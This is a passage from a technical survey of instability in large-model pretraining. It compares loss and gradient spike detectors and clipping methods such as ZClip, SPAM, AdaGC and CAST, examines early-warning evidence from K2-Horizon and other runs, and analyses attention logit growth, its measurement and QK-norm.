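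The K2 Team therefore measures each loss against the recent past. The robust z-score in *K2-V2* takes the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ and a trailing window $W(t)$ that covers about 1% of the run. It computes the median loss $m_t$ in that window and the median absolute deviation $D_t$, which is the typical distance of a loss from the rolling median:

$$D_t = \operatorname{median}\{\,|y_s - m_s| : s \in W(t)\,\}$$

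The z-score divides the current loss's height above the median by a rescaled version of that distance:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\, D_t}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations are normally distributed. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values barely change them. A step counts as a spike if $z_t$ exceeds 5, which would happen about once in 3.5 million steps under normal noise. *K2-Horizon* groups the flagged steps into episodes. An episode begins when $z_t$ first exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

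Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, score single gradient entries instead of the loss or the norm. Their gradient spike score divides the size of an entry at step $t$ by its average size over all steps of the run, from 0 to $T$:

$$\mathrm{GSS}(g_t) = \frac{|g_t|}{\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{j=0}^{T}|g_j|}$$

They count a score above 50 as a spike. The average includes the spike itself and later steps, so the score can only be calculated afterward.

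*ZClip* follows the gradient norm with two moving averages, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, each of which keeps 97% of its old value at every step. The z-score is

$$z_t = \frac{\|g_t\| - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and a spike is anything above 2.5. Normal noise would cross that line about once in 160 steps. An engineer on call would soon ignore such an alarm, but ZClip only trims the gradient in response, so a low threshold does little harm.

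Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, use the easiest rule to compute by hand. They count a relative spike whenever the gradient norm exceeds twice its median over the preceding 100 steps.

### The rules on one series

Suppose the last ten gradient norms were

0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.20, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.20, 0.21, 0.19.

The series has a mean and median of 0.20, a standard deviation of 0.011, and a median absolute deviation of 0.01. The table shows the scores for four possible values at the next step. The same series can be used for all four rules because the arithmetic is the same for a loss, a norm or a single entry. The SPAM score is calculated for a 1,000-step run in which the other 999 values average 0.20.

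| Next value | K2-V2 z-score (spike above 5) | ZClip z-score (above 2.5) | Multiple of median (above 2) | SPAM score (above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 47 | 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 796 | 1,077 | 60 | 57 |

Only ZClip reacts to 0.25. The K2-V2 rule also reacts at 0.30 and the CAST rule at 0.90, while the SPAM score stays below its threshold until the value reaches 12. A report of "no spikes" or "400 spikes" therefore means little unless it states the detection rule. The z-scores also depend on how much the gradient norm normally varies in the run. If the ten values had varied twice as much, both z-scores would halve, and the K2-V2 rule would no longer flag 0.30.

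### Width as well as height

A spike can have a high z-score without harming training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss once jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. The z-score was about 15, three times the threshold, but training continued unaffected. A loss of about 0.95 would already have counted as a spike in that stretch.

Restarting a large run uses extra compute, so the K2 Team wanted the monitor in *K2-V2* to ignore spikes that correct themselves. The monitor checks a window of recent losses. The lowest loss must exceed a floor, which shows that the loss stayed high throughout the window, and the highest must exceed a peak threshold, which rules out a slightly raised plateau. When both tests are met over a narrow window with low thresholds, the monitor messages the engineers. When they are met over a wider window with stricter thresholds, it automatically rolls the run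 back to the last checkpoint. The team rolls back wide spikes because they sometimes hurt benchmark performance.

For the largest K2-Horizon model, the rollback test required ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. Half of the first-phase episodes lasted four steps or fewer, too short to meet this test. The thresholds are absolute losses, and the K2 Team notes that they need retuning whenever the normal loss shifts. In the second phase, new data raised the average loss to 1.01 at step 50,000, so a floor of 0.97 would filter out very little. Nothing stops the monitor from resuming repeatedly from one checkpoint either, as it did when spikes kept recurring near step 199,555.

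*MXNorm* (McLean, Prince and colleagues, 2026) combines a spike's height and width into one number, the area of the loss curve that lies more than three standard deviations above its normal level. A spike that exceeds that threshold by 2 nats for one step has an area of 2, while one that exceeds it by 0.5 nats for 40 steps has an area of 20. The spike score of Wang and colleagues is less sensitive to gradual rises in loss. It is the percentage of losses at least ten standard deviations away from the average of the preceding 1,000, so a loss that climbs gradually can raise that average too and never be counted.

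### From detection to clipping

A detector that also specifies how far to shrink abnormal gradients is a clipping method. Ordinary clipping uses one limit for the whole model throughout training. Wang and colleagues object that the right limit usually falls during training and that different tensors spike at different times, so a single limit is too loose for some tensors and too tight for others.

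**SPAM** acts on single entries. Its spike score needs the whole history of every entry, so during training Huang and colleagues compare the squared entry with Adam's second moment $v_i$ instead. If the ratio exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the entry keeps its sign but shrinks to the limit:

$$\frac{g_i^2}{v_i} > \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\sqrt{\theta v_i}$$

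The ratio uses squares, so an entry 50 times its usual size gives 2,500. The test should use the second moment from before the current step, because if $v_i$ already includes the new gradient, the ratio can never exceed $1/(1-\beta_2)$, which is only 20 when $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

SPAM also resets both of Adam's moving averages at regular intervals, because a spike lingers in them, and then warms the learning rate up again over 150 steps. When Huang and colleagues simulated gradients with a mean of 0.1 and inserted one value of 10, the first moment took about 50 steps to recover, and the second was still distorted after more than 200. They also found that setting the spiked entries to zero in a 60-million-parameter model improved its final perplexity. This is direct evidence that spikes do harm, though from a very small model.

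**ZClip** rescales the whole gradient. If the z-score exceeds 2.5, the new norm is

$$\|g_t\| \leftarrow \mu + \frac{2.5^2}{z_t}\,\sigma$$

The more extreme the spike, the closer ZClip brings the norm to the mean. In the series above, a norm of 0.25 shrinks to 0.215, and a norm of 12 shrinks to almost exactly 0.20. ZClip then updates its averages with the clipped norm. If it used the raw value of 12, the threshold for the next step would jump from 0.23 to about 5.5, and a second spike of 5 would pass unclipped. In the paper's tests on a one-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, training diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed threshold of 1.0, but stayed stable with ZClip.

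**AdaGC**, the method of Wang and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps a separate moving average $\gamma_i$ of the gradient norm for each tensor $i$ and caps the tensor's norm at a small multiple of it:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\gamma_i}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues compared multiples from 1.03 to 1.05, which are very tight. A cap of 1.05 times an average of 0.20 would shrink even the ordinary value of 0.22 in the series above to 0.21. Gradients are large and fall quickly at the start of training, so AdaGC uses ordinary clipping for the first 100 steps. AdaGC improved benchmark accuracy by 1.3% to 2.5% over ordinary clipping across three models.

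**CAST** goes inside each matrix. A gradient matrix can be large in a few directions and moderate in all the others. Its singular values measure the size direction by direction, and ordinary clipping shrinks all of them by the same factor. CAST mostly shrinks the large ones, using a function from earlier work on spectral clipping:

$$\phi_\tau(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma/\tau)^2}}$$

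CAST clips a matrix's singular values using a threshold $\tau$, set to 1.3 times a moving average of the matrix's largest singular value after clipping. If that average is 1, then $\tau = 1.3$, and a singular value of 0.1 barely changes, 1 becomes 0.79, and 10 becomes 1.29. Some rows and columns always have larger gradients than others, so CAST first divides by their usual size, which it takes from Adam's second moment, and restores the scale after clipping. CAST uses a simpler cap for embeddings and experts, based on each tensor's own clipped norms.

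### CAST's comparison of spike counts

Li and colleagues trained the same 19-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with CAST and nine other methods, for 5,000 steps (84 billion tokens) each. They recorded the gradient norm before clipping and counted spikes from step 501, after warmup.

| Method | Median norm | Largest norm | Steps above 1 | Relative spikes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
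| CAST | 0.151 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1.874 |
| AdaGC | 0.134 | 1.05 | 1 | 6 | 1.887 |
| Spectral clipping, falling threshold | 0.165 | 1.19 | 2 | 21 | 1.895 |
| Spectral clipping, fixed threshold | 0.159 | 1.18 | 1 | 22 | 1.886 |
| GradientStabilizer | 0.170 | 4.17 | 5 | 31 | 1.903 |
| Global norm clipping | 0.154 | 15.16 | 10 | 38 | 1.896 |
| AGC (limit relative to weight size) | 0.143 | 3.94 | 25 | 52 | 1.886 |
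| Clipping single entries | 0.165 | 5.03 | 22 | 58 | 1.902 |
| ZClip | 0.154 | 918.79 | 52 | 75 | 1.894 |
| GradPower | 0.114 | 4.91 | 25 | 422 | 1.914 |

CAST had the fewest spikes and the lowest loss. Across the other nine methods, spike count and loss were only loosely related. AGC had 52 relative spikes but the lowest loss of these nine, while GradientStabilizer had 31 and one of the highest losses. Each method was run once, with one random seed, so ZClip's reading of 919 may be due to chance. The comparison was also short and could have missed late failures.

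One of the paper's component tests shows how a relative rule can mislead. When Li and colleagues replaced CAST's moving threshold with a fixed one, the run had only six relative spikes, as few as AdaGC, but its norm exceeded 1 on 194 steps and its validation loss of 1.922 was the worst in the study. The norm probably stayed high for long stretches, which raised the median of the preceding 100 steps, so values that would have looked extreme earlier no longer stood out. Logging an absolute count as well as a relative one would reveal this problem.

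### How clipping changes the record

Clipping affects later gradient norms even when they are recorded before clipping, because the clipped gradient updates the parameters and Adam's averages, which affect every later gradient. The ten runs above used the same recorded data settings and learning rate, yet their counts of relative spikes ranged from 1 to 422. A low count under CAST or AdaGC therefore cannot show how stable the model would be with ordinary clipping.

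Methods that average their own clipped output also adapt slowly to a real change. AdaGC's average can grow at each step by a factor of at most

$$1 + (1-\beta)(\lambda_{\mathrm{rel}} - 1)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the old average it keeps. With $\beta = 0.98$ and a cap of 1.05, this is 0.1% per step. If a tensor's true gradient norm jumped tenfold and stayed there, AdaGC would keep clipping it for about 2,300 steps, and a log of clipped norms would show a smooth climb in place of the jump. It would look like the harmless drift of a healthy run.

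A team using an adaptive method should therefore log the raw norm, the current threshold and the factor applied for each group that the method treats separately. It should also log skipped steps. Even so, some faults change the weights while the raw norm looks normal.

### Reports that the gradient norm gives early warning

Several teams have reported that the gradient norm rises before the loss does. *GLM-130B* (2022) found that training of its bilingual, 130-billion-parameter model usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm. The abnormal gradients usually came from the embedding layer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that larger spikes in the gradient norm often preceded loss spikes in OLMo-0424, the previous run of the open OLMo models. The norm also grew slowly over the whole run, and spikes became more frequent as it did.

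Huang and colleagues found that gradient spikes in small models coincided with small bumps in the loss. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a slower build-up, in which the gradient norm began climbing steadily after about 12,000 steps, four and a half days into the run. Some of the norm's sudden jumps lined up with jumps in the validation loss. The team believed the rising norm caused its problems, and found that the weights of one normalisation layer showed an abnormal trend at about the same time.

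*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tests whether loss spikes follow a warning signal more often than chance would predict. The signal is a spike in the size of the embedding layer's gradient relative to Adam's second moment, which is a different quantity from the gradient norm. In one image model, 13 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after a spike in this ratio, and each loss spike had a 1% probability of doing so by chance. In the same test on a different layer, none of the loss spikes followed a spike in the ratio.

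These reports mostly start from a loss spike and look backwards, whereas someone watching a live run sees a gradient spike and has to judge whether a loss spike will follow. Gradient spikes can rarely lead to loss spikes even if every loss spike has a gradient spike before it. In OLMo-0424, the gradient norm spiked more often than the loss, so many gradient spikes were not followed by a loss spike. In the *OPEN-1B* run of more than 64,000 steps, the norm exceeded 1.0 on 0.16% of steps, or roughly a hundred times. Each excursion lasted a single step and was harmless, with the norm recovering immediately.

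A lead of a few steps also has a simple mechanical explanation. The loss and gradient at step $t$ are computed from the same batch and parameters, before the optimizer's update. If an abnormal gradient causes a bad update, the loss cannot reflect it until step $t+1$. Momentum then spreads the effect over later steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about a third of a gradient's contribution to the first moment remains after ten steps. An early spike in the gradient norm can therefore be the start of the same event that later raises the loss.

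### The K2-Horizon spike record

The most thorough test is in *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), for which the K2 Team applied one detector, the robust z-score, to the complete pretraining history of six models. Accepted episodes are those on the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model, while erased episodes are on branches that the team discarded when it resumed from a checkpoint. A rollback here means rewinding the run by more than 250 steps.

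| Model | Steps | Accepted episodes | Accepted per 100,000 steps | All episodes in first 40% of run | Erased episodes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.6M | 65 | 11 | 91% | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1M | 225 | 20 | 46% | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1M | 403 | 37 | 43% | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1M | 100 | 9 | 52% | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 1.1M | 30 | 3 | 67% | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
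| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 0.21M | 83 | 40 | 49% | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 0.24M | 71 | 30 | 62% | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The 7B model spiked four times as often as the 32B model, although both trained on the same batches in the same order, so the spike rate does not simply rise with size. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models also shared their batches, and they had 225 and 30 spikes respectively. Data alone can't account for these differences. However, the z-score measures a jump relative to each run's own noise, so a smaller jump counts as a spike in a model with a quieter loss curve.

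The final model's accepted trajectory leaves out many of the spikes that occurred in training. In phase 1 of the largest model, 69% of the episodes were on erased branches. Some of these are repeats, because a run that resumes from a checkpoint can spike again at the same place. The accepted episodes were also large, with a median peak z-score of about 17 in phase 1 and a maximum of about 950.

Spikes in K2-V2 occurred overwhelmingly in the first 40% of training, but most K2-Horizon models continued to spike throughout. The K2 Team suspects this is because the learning rate decayed in K2-V2 but stayed at its peak in the K2-Horizon runs that kept spiking. The 0.9B K2-Horizon model fits that explanation, since its learning rate also decayed and 91% of its spike episodes came early. However, this evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from a single run of the smallest model in the family.

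### What the last ten steps add

The K2 Team used this record to model the probability that a spike would begin at the next step, given the recent gradient norms. It fitted the model for both phases of the 375B run, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and for the number of recent spikes. Spikes cluster, so without these controls a high norm left over from one spike could appear to predict the next.

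The result is in odds, the probability $p$ of an event divided by $1-p$. In the standard form of such a model,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x + \text{controls}$$

where $x$ is how far the logarithm of the gradient norm lies above normal over some earlier window, in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds by $e^b$. For the last ten steps before a spike, this factor was 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. For the period from 11 to 100 steps before, the K2 Team found no measurable effect, and the confidence intervals included 1 in both phases.

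Spikes are so rare that one remains unlikely even when its odds nearly double. Phase 1 had 83 accepted episodes in 210,000 steps, so the chance that one begins at any given step is about 0.04%. The next table applies the factor of 1.9 to that rate.

| Gradient norm over the last ten steps | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a spike begins at the next step | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
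| Normal | 1 | 0.04% | – |
| 1 standard deviation high | 1.9 | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 2 standard deviations high | 3.6 | 0.14% | 99.9% |
| 3 standard deviations high | 6.9 | 0.27% | 99.7% |

The lower rows depend on each further standard deviation having the same effect, which may not hold for extreme values. If an alarm counted as correct when a spike began at any of the next ten steps, its chance of being correct would rise at most about tenfold, to 2.7% in the last row. Adding the 184 erased episodes while still dividing by 210,000 steps gives a base rate of 0.13%. That is an overestimate, but even with it, more than 99.7% of alarms at one standard deviation would be false.

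The K2 Team does not treat even the ten-step signal as a warning, because the rise comes so close to the spike that it may be part of the spike. *GLM-130B* also reports a lead of a few steps, but the two disagree on what to call it. Ten steps is far too little time for an engineer to act, and the K2-Horizon monitor checked the loss only every 30 minutes. The gradient norm does rise early enough for software that clips a gradient or skips an update, which can act within a single step. False alarms also matter less there, since a needless clip disrupts training much less than a needless rollback.

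The regression covers only one model and uses the global norm, which can dilute a change in a single layer. It also uses only the previous 100 steps, so it does not test the slow rise over thousands of steps that the BloombergGPT and OLMo teams saw. Such a rise may well indicate that a run has become more prone to spikes, even if it can't show when the next one will come.

### The slingshot study

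A second study from November 2026 reports far better warnings. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97. Such models can develop slingshot spikes, which are sharp rises in the loss. At these spikes, the network's internal features change quickly and its accuracy on new examples often improves.

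The researchers defined a spike as a rise in the loss to at least ten times its recent median, and counted a warning as correct if it came within the 500 updates before a spike. They set each rule's threshold on one group of runs and tested it on others. A rule based on the minimum gradient norm since the previous check detected 22 of 23 spikes in advance, with 2.34 false alarms per 10,000 updates. That is about 22 false alarms in total, so roughly half of the rule's alarms were correct.

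The spikes could be detected from several ordinary quantities without the gradient norm. A rule based on the minimum loss caught all 23 spikes at the same false-alarm rate, and so did one based on the weight norm. A rule based on how much the loss fluctuates from step to step also caught all 23, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. With so few spikes, the difference between catching 22 and 23 is not meaningful.

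Part of the contrast with *K2-Horizon* comes from the scoring. The 23 warning periods of 500 updates each together covered up to 9% of the 128,000 updates in the test runs, so a random alarm had up to a 9% chance of being right. The regression in *K2-Horizon* concerns a spike at one particular step, which is a much rarer event.

The training problem is different too. Modular addition has a small, fixed set of examples that the network can fit almost perfectly. Once it does, the loss and gradients become tiny, which is probably why a minimum is informative. A language model in pretraining keeps receiving new text and never approaches zero loss, and variation between batches hides small changes in the gradient. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports a possible link between the two settings. In its language-model experiments, the gradient norms of certain layers shrank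 before a spike, but batch noise made the spike hard to predict precisely.

This leaves open whether an unusually low norm, in the right layer and over several hundred steps, could warn of spikes in a large run. At the small models' false-alarm rate, this rule would raise about 49 false alarms in phase 1 of the 375B run, which had 83 accepted episodes. Many teams would tolerate that rate. The K2 Team has published its training logs, so other researchers can test at least a global-norm version of the rule.

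## Checking for attention logit growth

An alarm on the loss or gradient norm is rarely enough to identify its cause. Attention logits are a good first thing to check, because their growth has ended large runs before and one number per attention head is enough to track them. Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. Wortsman and colleagues trace reports of the problem to two earlier papers. Dehghani and colleagues saw attention logits become very large in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and Zhai and colleagues named the resulting state attention entropy collapse.

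### From larger weights to one-hot attention

If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between query $i$ and key $j$, their attention logit is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Attention logits can grow because the query and key vectors get longer or because they align more closely. Wortsman and colleagues found that the vectors got longer but their cosine similarity did not increase.

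Longer queries and keys come mostly from larger weights, because a normalisation layer fixes the scale of the vectors $x$ that enter attention. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, gives the limit

$$|q_i \cdot k_j| \le \|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|W_q\|_2\,\|W_k\|_2$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The logits therefore depend on the square of the weights' size. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is why they are the first quantity to get out of hand, since nothing else in the networks they tested had this dependence.

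The softmax then turns large logits into extreme weights. Suppose one token's logit exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$ in a context of $T$ tokens. The weight left for all the other tokens together is at most

$$1 - a_{\max} \le (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}$$

as Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, notes. With 4,096 tokens, a gap of 10 leaves them at most 19% of the weight, and a gap of 20 leaves less than 0.001%. The weights are then practically one-hot, meaning that one is 1 and the rest are 0.

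Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 8.3 nats when a token attends equally to 4,096 tokens and zero when it attends to only one. Some useful heads attend to only one or two tokens, so low entropy in one head is not a fault by itself. A steady fall in many heads, or a sudden fall, is more worrying.

### The gradient through the softmax

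Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output $o_i$. Increasing the weight $a_{ij}$ adds more of the value $v_j$ to the output, so the loss changes at the rate $g_i \cdot v_j$. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial z_{im}} = a_{ij}\,(\delta_{jm} - a_{im})$$

where $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule combines the two:

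$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{im}} = \sum_j (g_i\cdot v_j)\,a_{ij}\,(\delta_{jm}-a_{im}) = a_{im}\; g_i\cdot(v_m - o_i)$$

A logit therefore receives a gradient only if its token has some weight and a value that differs from the current output. Since $z_{im} = q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}$, the gradient of the query is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m a_{im}\,\big[g_i\cdot(v_m - o_i)\big]\,k_m$$

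Growing logits affect this gradient in two opposite ways. Longer keys make it larger, because $k_m$ multiplies every term. Softmax saturation makes it vanish, because once one token has nearly all the weight, $a_{im}$ is close to zero for every other token, and $o_i$ is nearly equal to $v_m$ for the dominant token. The gradient of a key has the same form, with queries in place of keys.

With only two keys, the competition between these effects is easy to calculate. If the first key's logit is higher by $\Delta$, its weight is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ and

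$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\big[g\cdot(v_1 - v_2)\big]\,(k_1 - k_2)$$

The table assumes that the query and both keys lengthen by the same factor while everything else stays fixed. The logit gap then grows with the square of that factor.

| Logit gap | Weight on the stronger key | $p(1-p)$ | Attention entropy (nats) | Query gradient, relative to a gap of 2 |
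|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $4\times10^{-8}$ | $6\times10^{-8}$ |

The effect of saturation quickly outweighs that of longer keys. As the logit gap grows from 2 to 20, the keys become only 3.2 times longer, but the query gradient shrinks by a factor of about 16 million.

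### Why the gradient norm can go either way

A real head processes thousands of queries, and some of them will have two keys that are nearly tied. For these queries, $p(1-p)$ stays near its maximum of 0.25 however large the logits are, so longer keys make the gradient grow. When logits are large, a small update can also break a tie and abruptly change the head's output, which can produce large gradients elsewhere in the network. For example, if two keys are tied at a logit of 10,000, making one of them 0.1% longer adds 10 to its logit and raises its weight from 50% to 99.995%.

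The gradient norm may thus fall as heads saturate, rise because of near-ties, or barely change if only a few heads are affected, so it can't confirm or rule out logit growth on its own. Group norms for the query and key matrices help locate the problem, but they can't replace measuring the logits.

### Wortsman and colleagues' experiments

Wortsman and colleagues showed that this failure, first seen in a very large model, also occurs in small ones if the learning rate is high enough. They trained language models of many sizes on web text, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With QK-norm, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained to a low loss even at 0.3. Neither dividing the logits by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$ nor using µParam, a scheme that adjusts learning rates to a model's width, removed the need for QK-norm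 at high learning rates.

To find a warning level, the researchers then recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer, which typically had the largest values, at step 2,000 of each run. Every run with a logit above 10,000 diverged. At each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit as a function of model size. For a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-norm. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

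This is unusually good evidence because the prediction came before the run. But it is one prediction for one model, and the threshold is for logits measured around step 2,000. Much earlier, the logits were uninformative, and much later, the unstable runs had already diverged. The default warmup lasted 5,000 steps, so the learning rate at step 2,000 was only 40% of its peak. The same threshold may not apply at step 200,000 of another team's run.

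The correlation also doesn't show whether large logits cause the failure or merely accompany it. To test this, Wortsman and colleagues induced large logits in a network of 10 million parameters by rescaling the queries and keys to a root mean square of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which set the largest logit to approximately $\kappa$. The loss got worse at around $\kappa = 1{,}000$. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, it was higher than the loss of a version with no attention or feed-forward layers, which could use only the current token to predict the next. Large logits alone can therefore raise the loss. However, the test affected the whole network, while natural growth often affects only a few heads.

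### Is softmax saturation the cause?

Wortsman and colleagues found that saturation, the usual explanation for the harm, can't be the only explanation. The instability still occurred when they replaced the softmax with squared ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and squares the positive ones. Because this function is pointwise, each weight depends only on its own logit and never saturates.

Attention weights in the squared ReLU version have no upper limit. If the query and key matrices both double, a positive logit quadruples and its attention weight grows sixteenfold. The same initial growth in queries and keys may therefore cause the two versions to fail in different ways.

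A bounded function gave a different result. Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Better Models, Faster Training*, compared the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 without reference to the others:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{ij}+b)}}, \qquad b = -\log n$$

where $n$ is the sequence length. They trained two models of 160 million parameters for 80,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens, deliberately without gradient clipping. These were not language models. They learned to fill in masked genes in data from single cells.

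The softmax model learned normally for the first 40,000 steps, and its loss fell from about 10 to 3. It diverged at about step 55,600. The global gradient norm rose from about 100 to 1.6 million, the largest attention score in the first layer rose from about 20 to 230 million, and the loss returned to about 10. The sigmoid model finished all 80,000 steps with a gradient norm between 10 and 100.

The test shows how extreme the gradient norm can become when nothing limits it, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The paper attributes the sigmoid's stability partly to its derivative, which never exceeds 1/4, but the entries of the softmax derivative have the same bound, since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4. The paper's other explanation, that sigmoid weights do not compete with each other, is more plausible. The difference could also be due to chance, because each model ran only once, with the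 same random seed. Softmax models in the same paper trained without trouble when they used clipping and shorter sequences, so the harsh conditions of this test also contributed.

Yoshihara's experiments suggest that attention is especially sensitive to growing weights. He trained 124-million-parameter language models with a version of the Muon optimizer that constrains weight matrices. One constraint fixes their singular values, while a looser one lets them grow. Both models with the looser constraint on attention became unstable as the singular values of the attention matrices exploded. When only the feed-forward matrices had the looser constraint, their singular values also grew, but training stayed stable and reached the lowest loss in the study. Yoshihara did not measure the logits. He also applied no weight decay to the constrained matrices, and weight decay might have prevented the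 failure.

### Measuring the largest logit

The usual statistic is the largest logit that each head $h$ produces anywhere in a batch $B$, which *Kimi K2* defines as

$$S^h_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\max_{X\in B}\,\max_{i,j}\; q^h_i\cdot k^h_j$$

Finding the largest attention logit by storing them all takes a lot of memory, because a sequence of 8,192 tokens has 67 million logits per head. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, avoid this storage by computing the logits in small blocks and discarding each block after use. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, point out that reading the maximum then requires either a modified kernel or a second computation, both of which they consider unacceptable in a large run.

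The Kimi Team nevertheless used the maximum throughout the training of a trillion-parameter model. Its algorithm takes a value that the forward pass has already computed. To prevent overflow, softmax code subtracts the largest logit $m_i$ for each query before it applies the exponential:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}-m_i}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_{i\ell}-m_i}}$$

A fused kernel therefore already tracks $m_i$. Someone has to modify it to return the largest $m_i$ for each head, but this adds little computation.

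A team that can't modify the kernel has several alternatives:

- **Read the softmax denominator.** FlashAttention saves its logarithm, $L_i = \log\sum_j e^{z_{ij}}$, for the backward pass. This gives the maximum to within the logarithm of the context length, because $m_i \le L_i \le m_i + \log T$. For 8,192 tokens the error is at most 9, which is negligible for a logit of 1,000 but not for a threshold of 30.
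- **Multiply norms.** The largest logit can't exceed $\max_i\|q_i\|\,\max_j\|k_j\|/\sqrt{d_h}$. This limit is cheap to compute but ignores the angles between queries and keys. A low value rules out logit growth, but a high value only calls for a closer look.
- **Recompute a sample.** *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) periodically recorded logit statistics on a dedicated subset of the data. A small sample can miss the largest logit in a full batch, but a fixed one makes values from different steps comparable.

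Another cheap statistic, from *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), compares a head's largest squared key norm with the average:

$$\mu_K = \frac{T\,\max_j \|k_j\|^2}{\sum_j\|k_j\|^2}$$

In 16 finished models, 99.8% of heads had a $\mu_K$ of 5 or less. The paper suggests 5 as a warning threshold but has not tested it during training. The statistic detects when a few keys are unusually long, but not general logit growth, because doubling every key leaves $\mu_K$ unchanged.

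Huang, Wang and colleagues instead monitor how the product $W_qW_k^\top$ changes over a window of training steps, which requires only the saved weights. In a test with artificial rounding faults in FlashAttention, their measure began to differ from that of a healthy run while the loss and gradient norm were both still falling, about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise.

Whichever method a team uses, it should record a separate value for each head. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes attention failure as a loss of control in one head of one layer, and finds that layer-wide controls react too slowly. An average over 64 heads would hide such a failure. If one head's largest logit rises from 20 to 500 and the others stay at 20, the average rises only to 27.5.

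### Large logits in working models

A model can have high attention logits and still be stable. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had logits above 100. The paper identifies them as attention-sink heads, which send much of their attention to one fixed token, often the first. Constant terms in this model's queries and keys produce the large logits. During further training, the maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value.

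By contrast, *Kimi K2* reports that logits above 1,000 usually led to instability in its experiments, with large loss spikes and occasional divergence. Runs on noisy data can also diverge at logits well below Wortsman and colleagues' threshold of 10,000. No single threshold works for all models. A head whose logits have stayed at 4,800 for a long time is less suspicious than one whose logits rose from 50 to 800 over the last few thousand steps, particularly if its query and key norms have also been growing.

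### QK-norm

QK-norm is the simplest way to prevent logit growth. With RMSNorm, every normalised query and key has length $\sqrt{d_h}$, so before any learned gain

$$|z_{ij}| \le \frac{\sqrt{d_h}\,\sqrt{d_h}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sqrt{d_h}$$

For 128-dimensional vectors, the limit is 11.3. Larger weights in the query and key matrices no longer produce larger logits. However, QK-norm does not guarantee high attention entropy. With $d_h = 64$ and 8,192 tokens, one logit could be 8 and all the others −8, which would give that token 99.9% of the attention weight.

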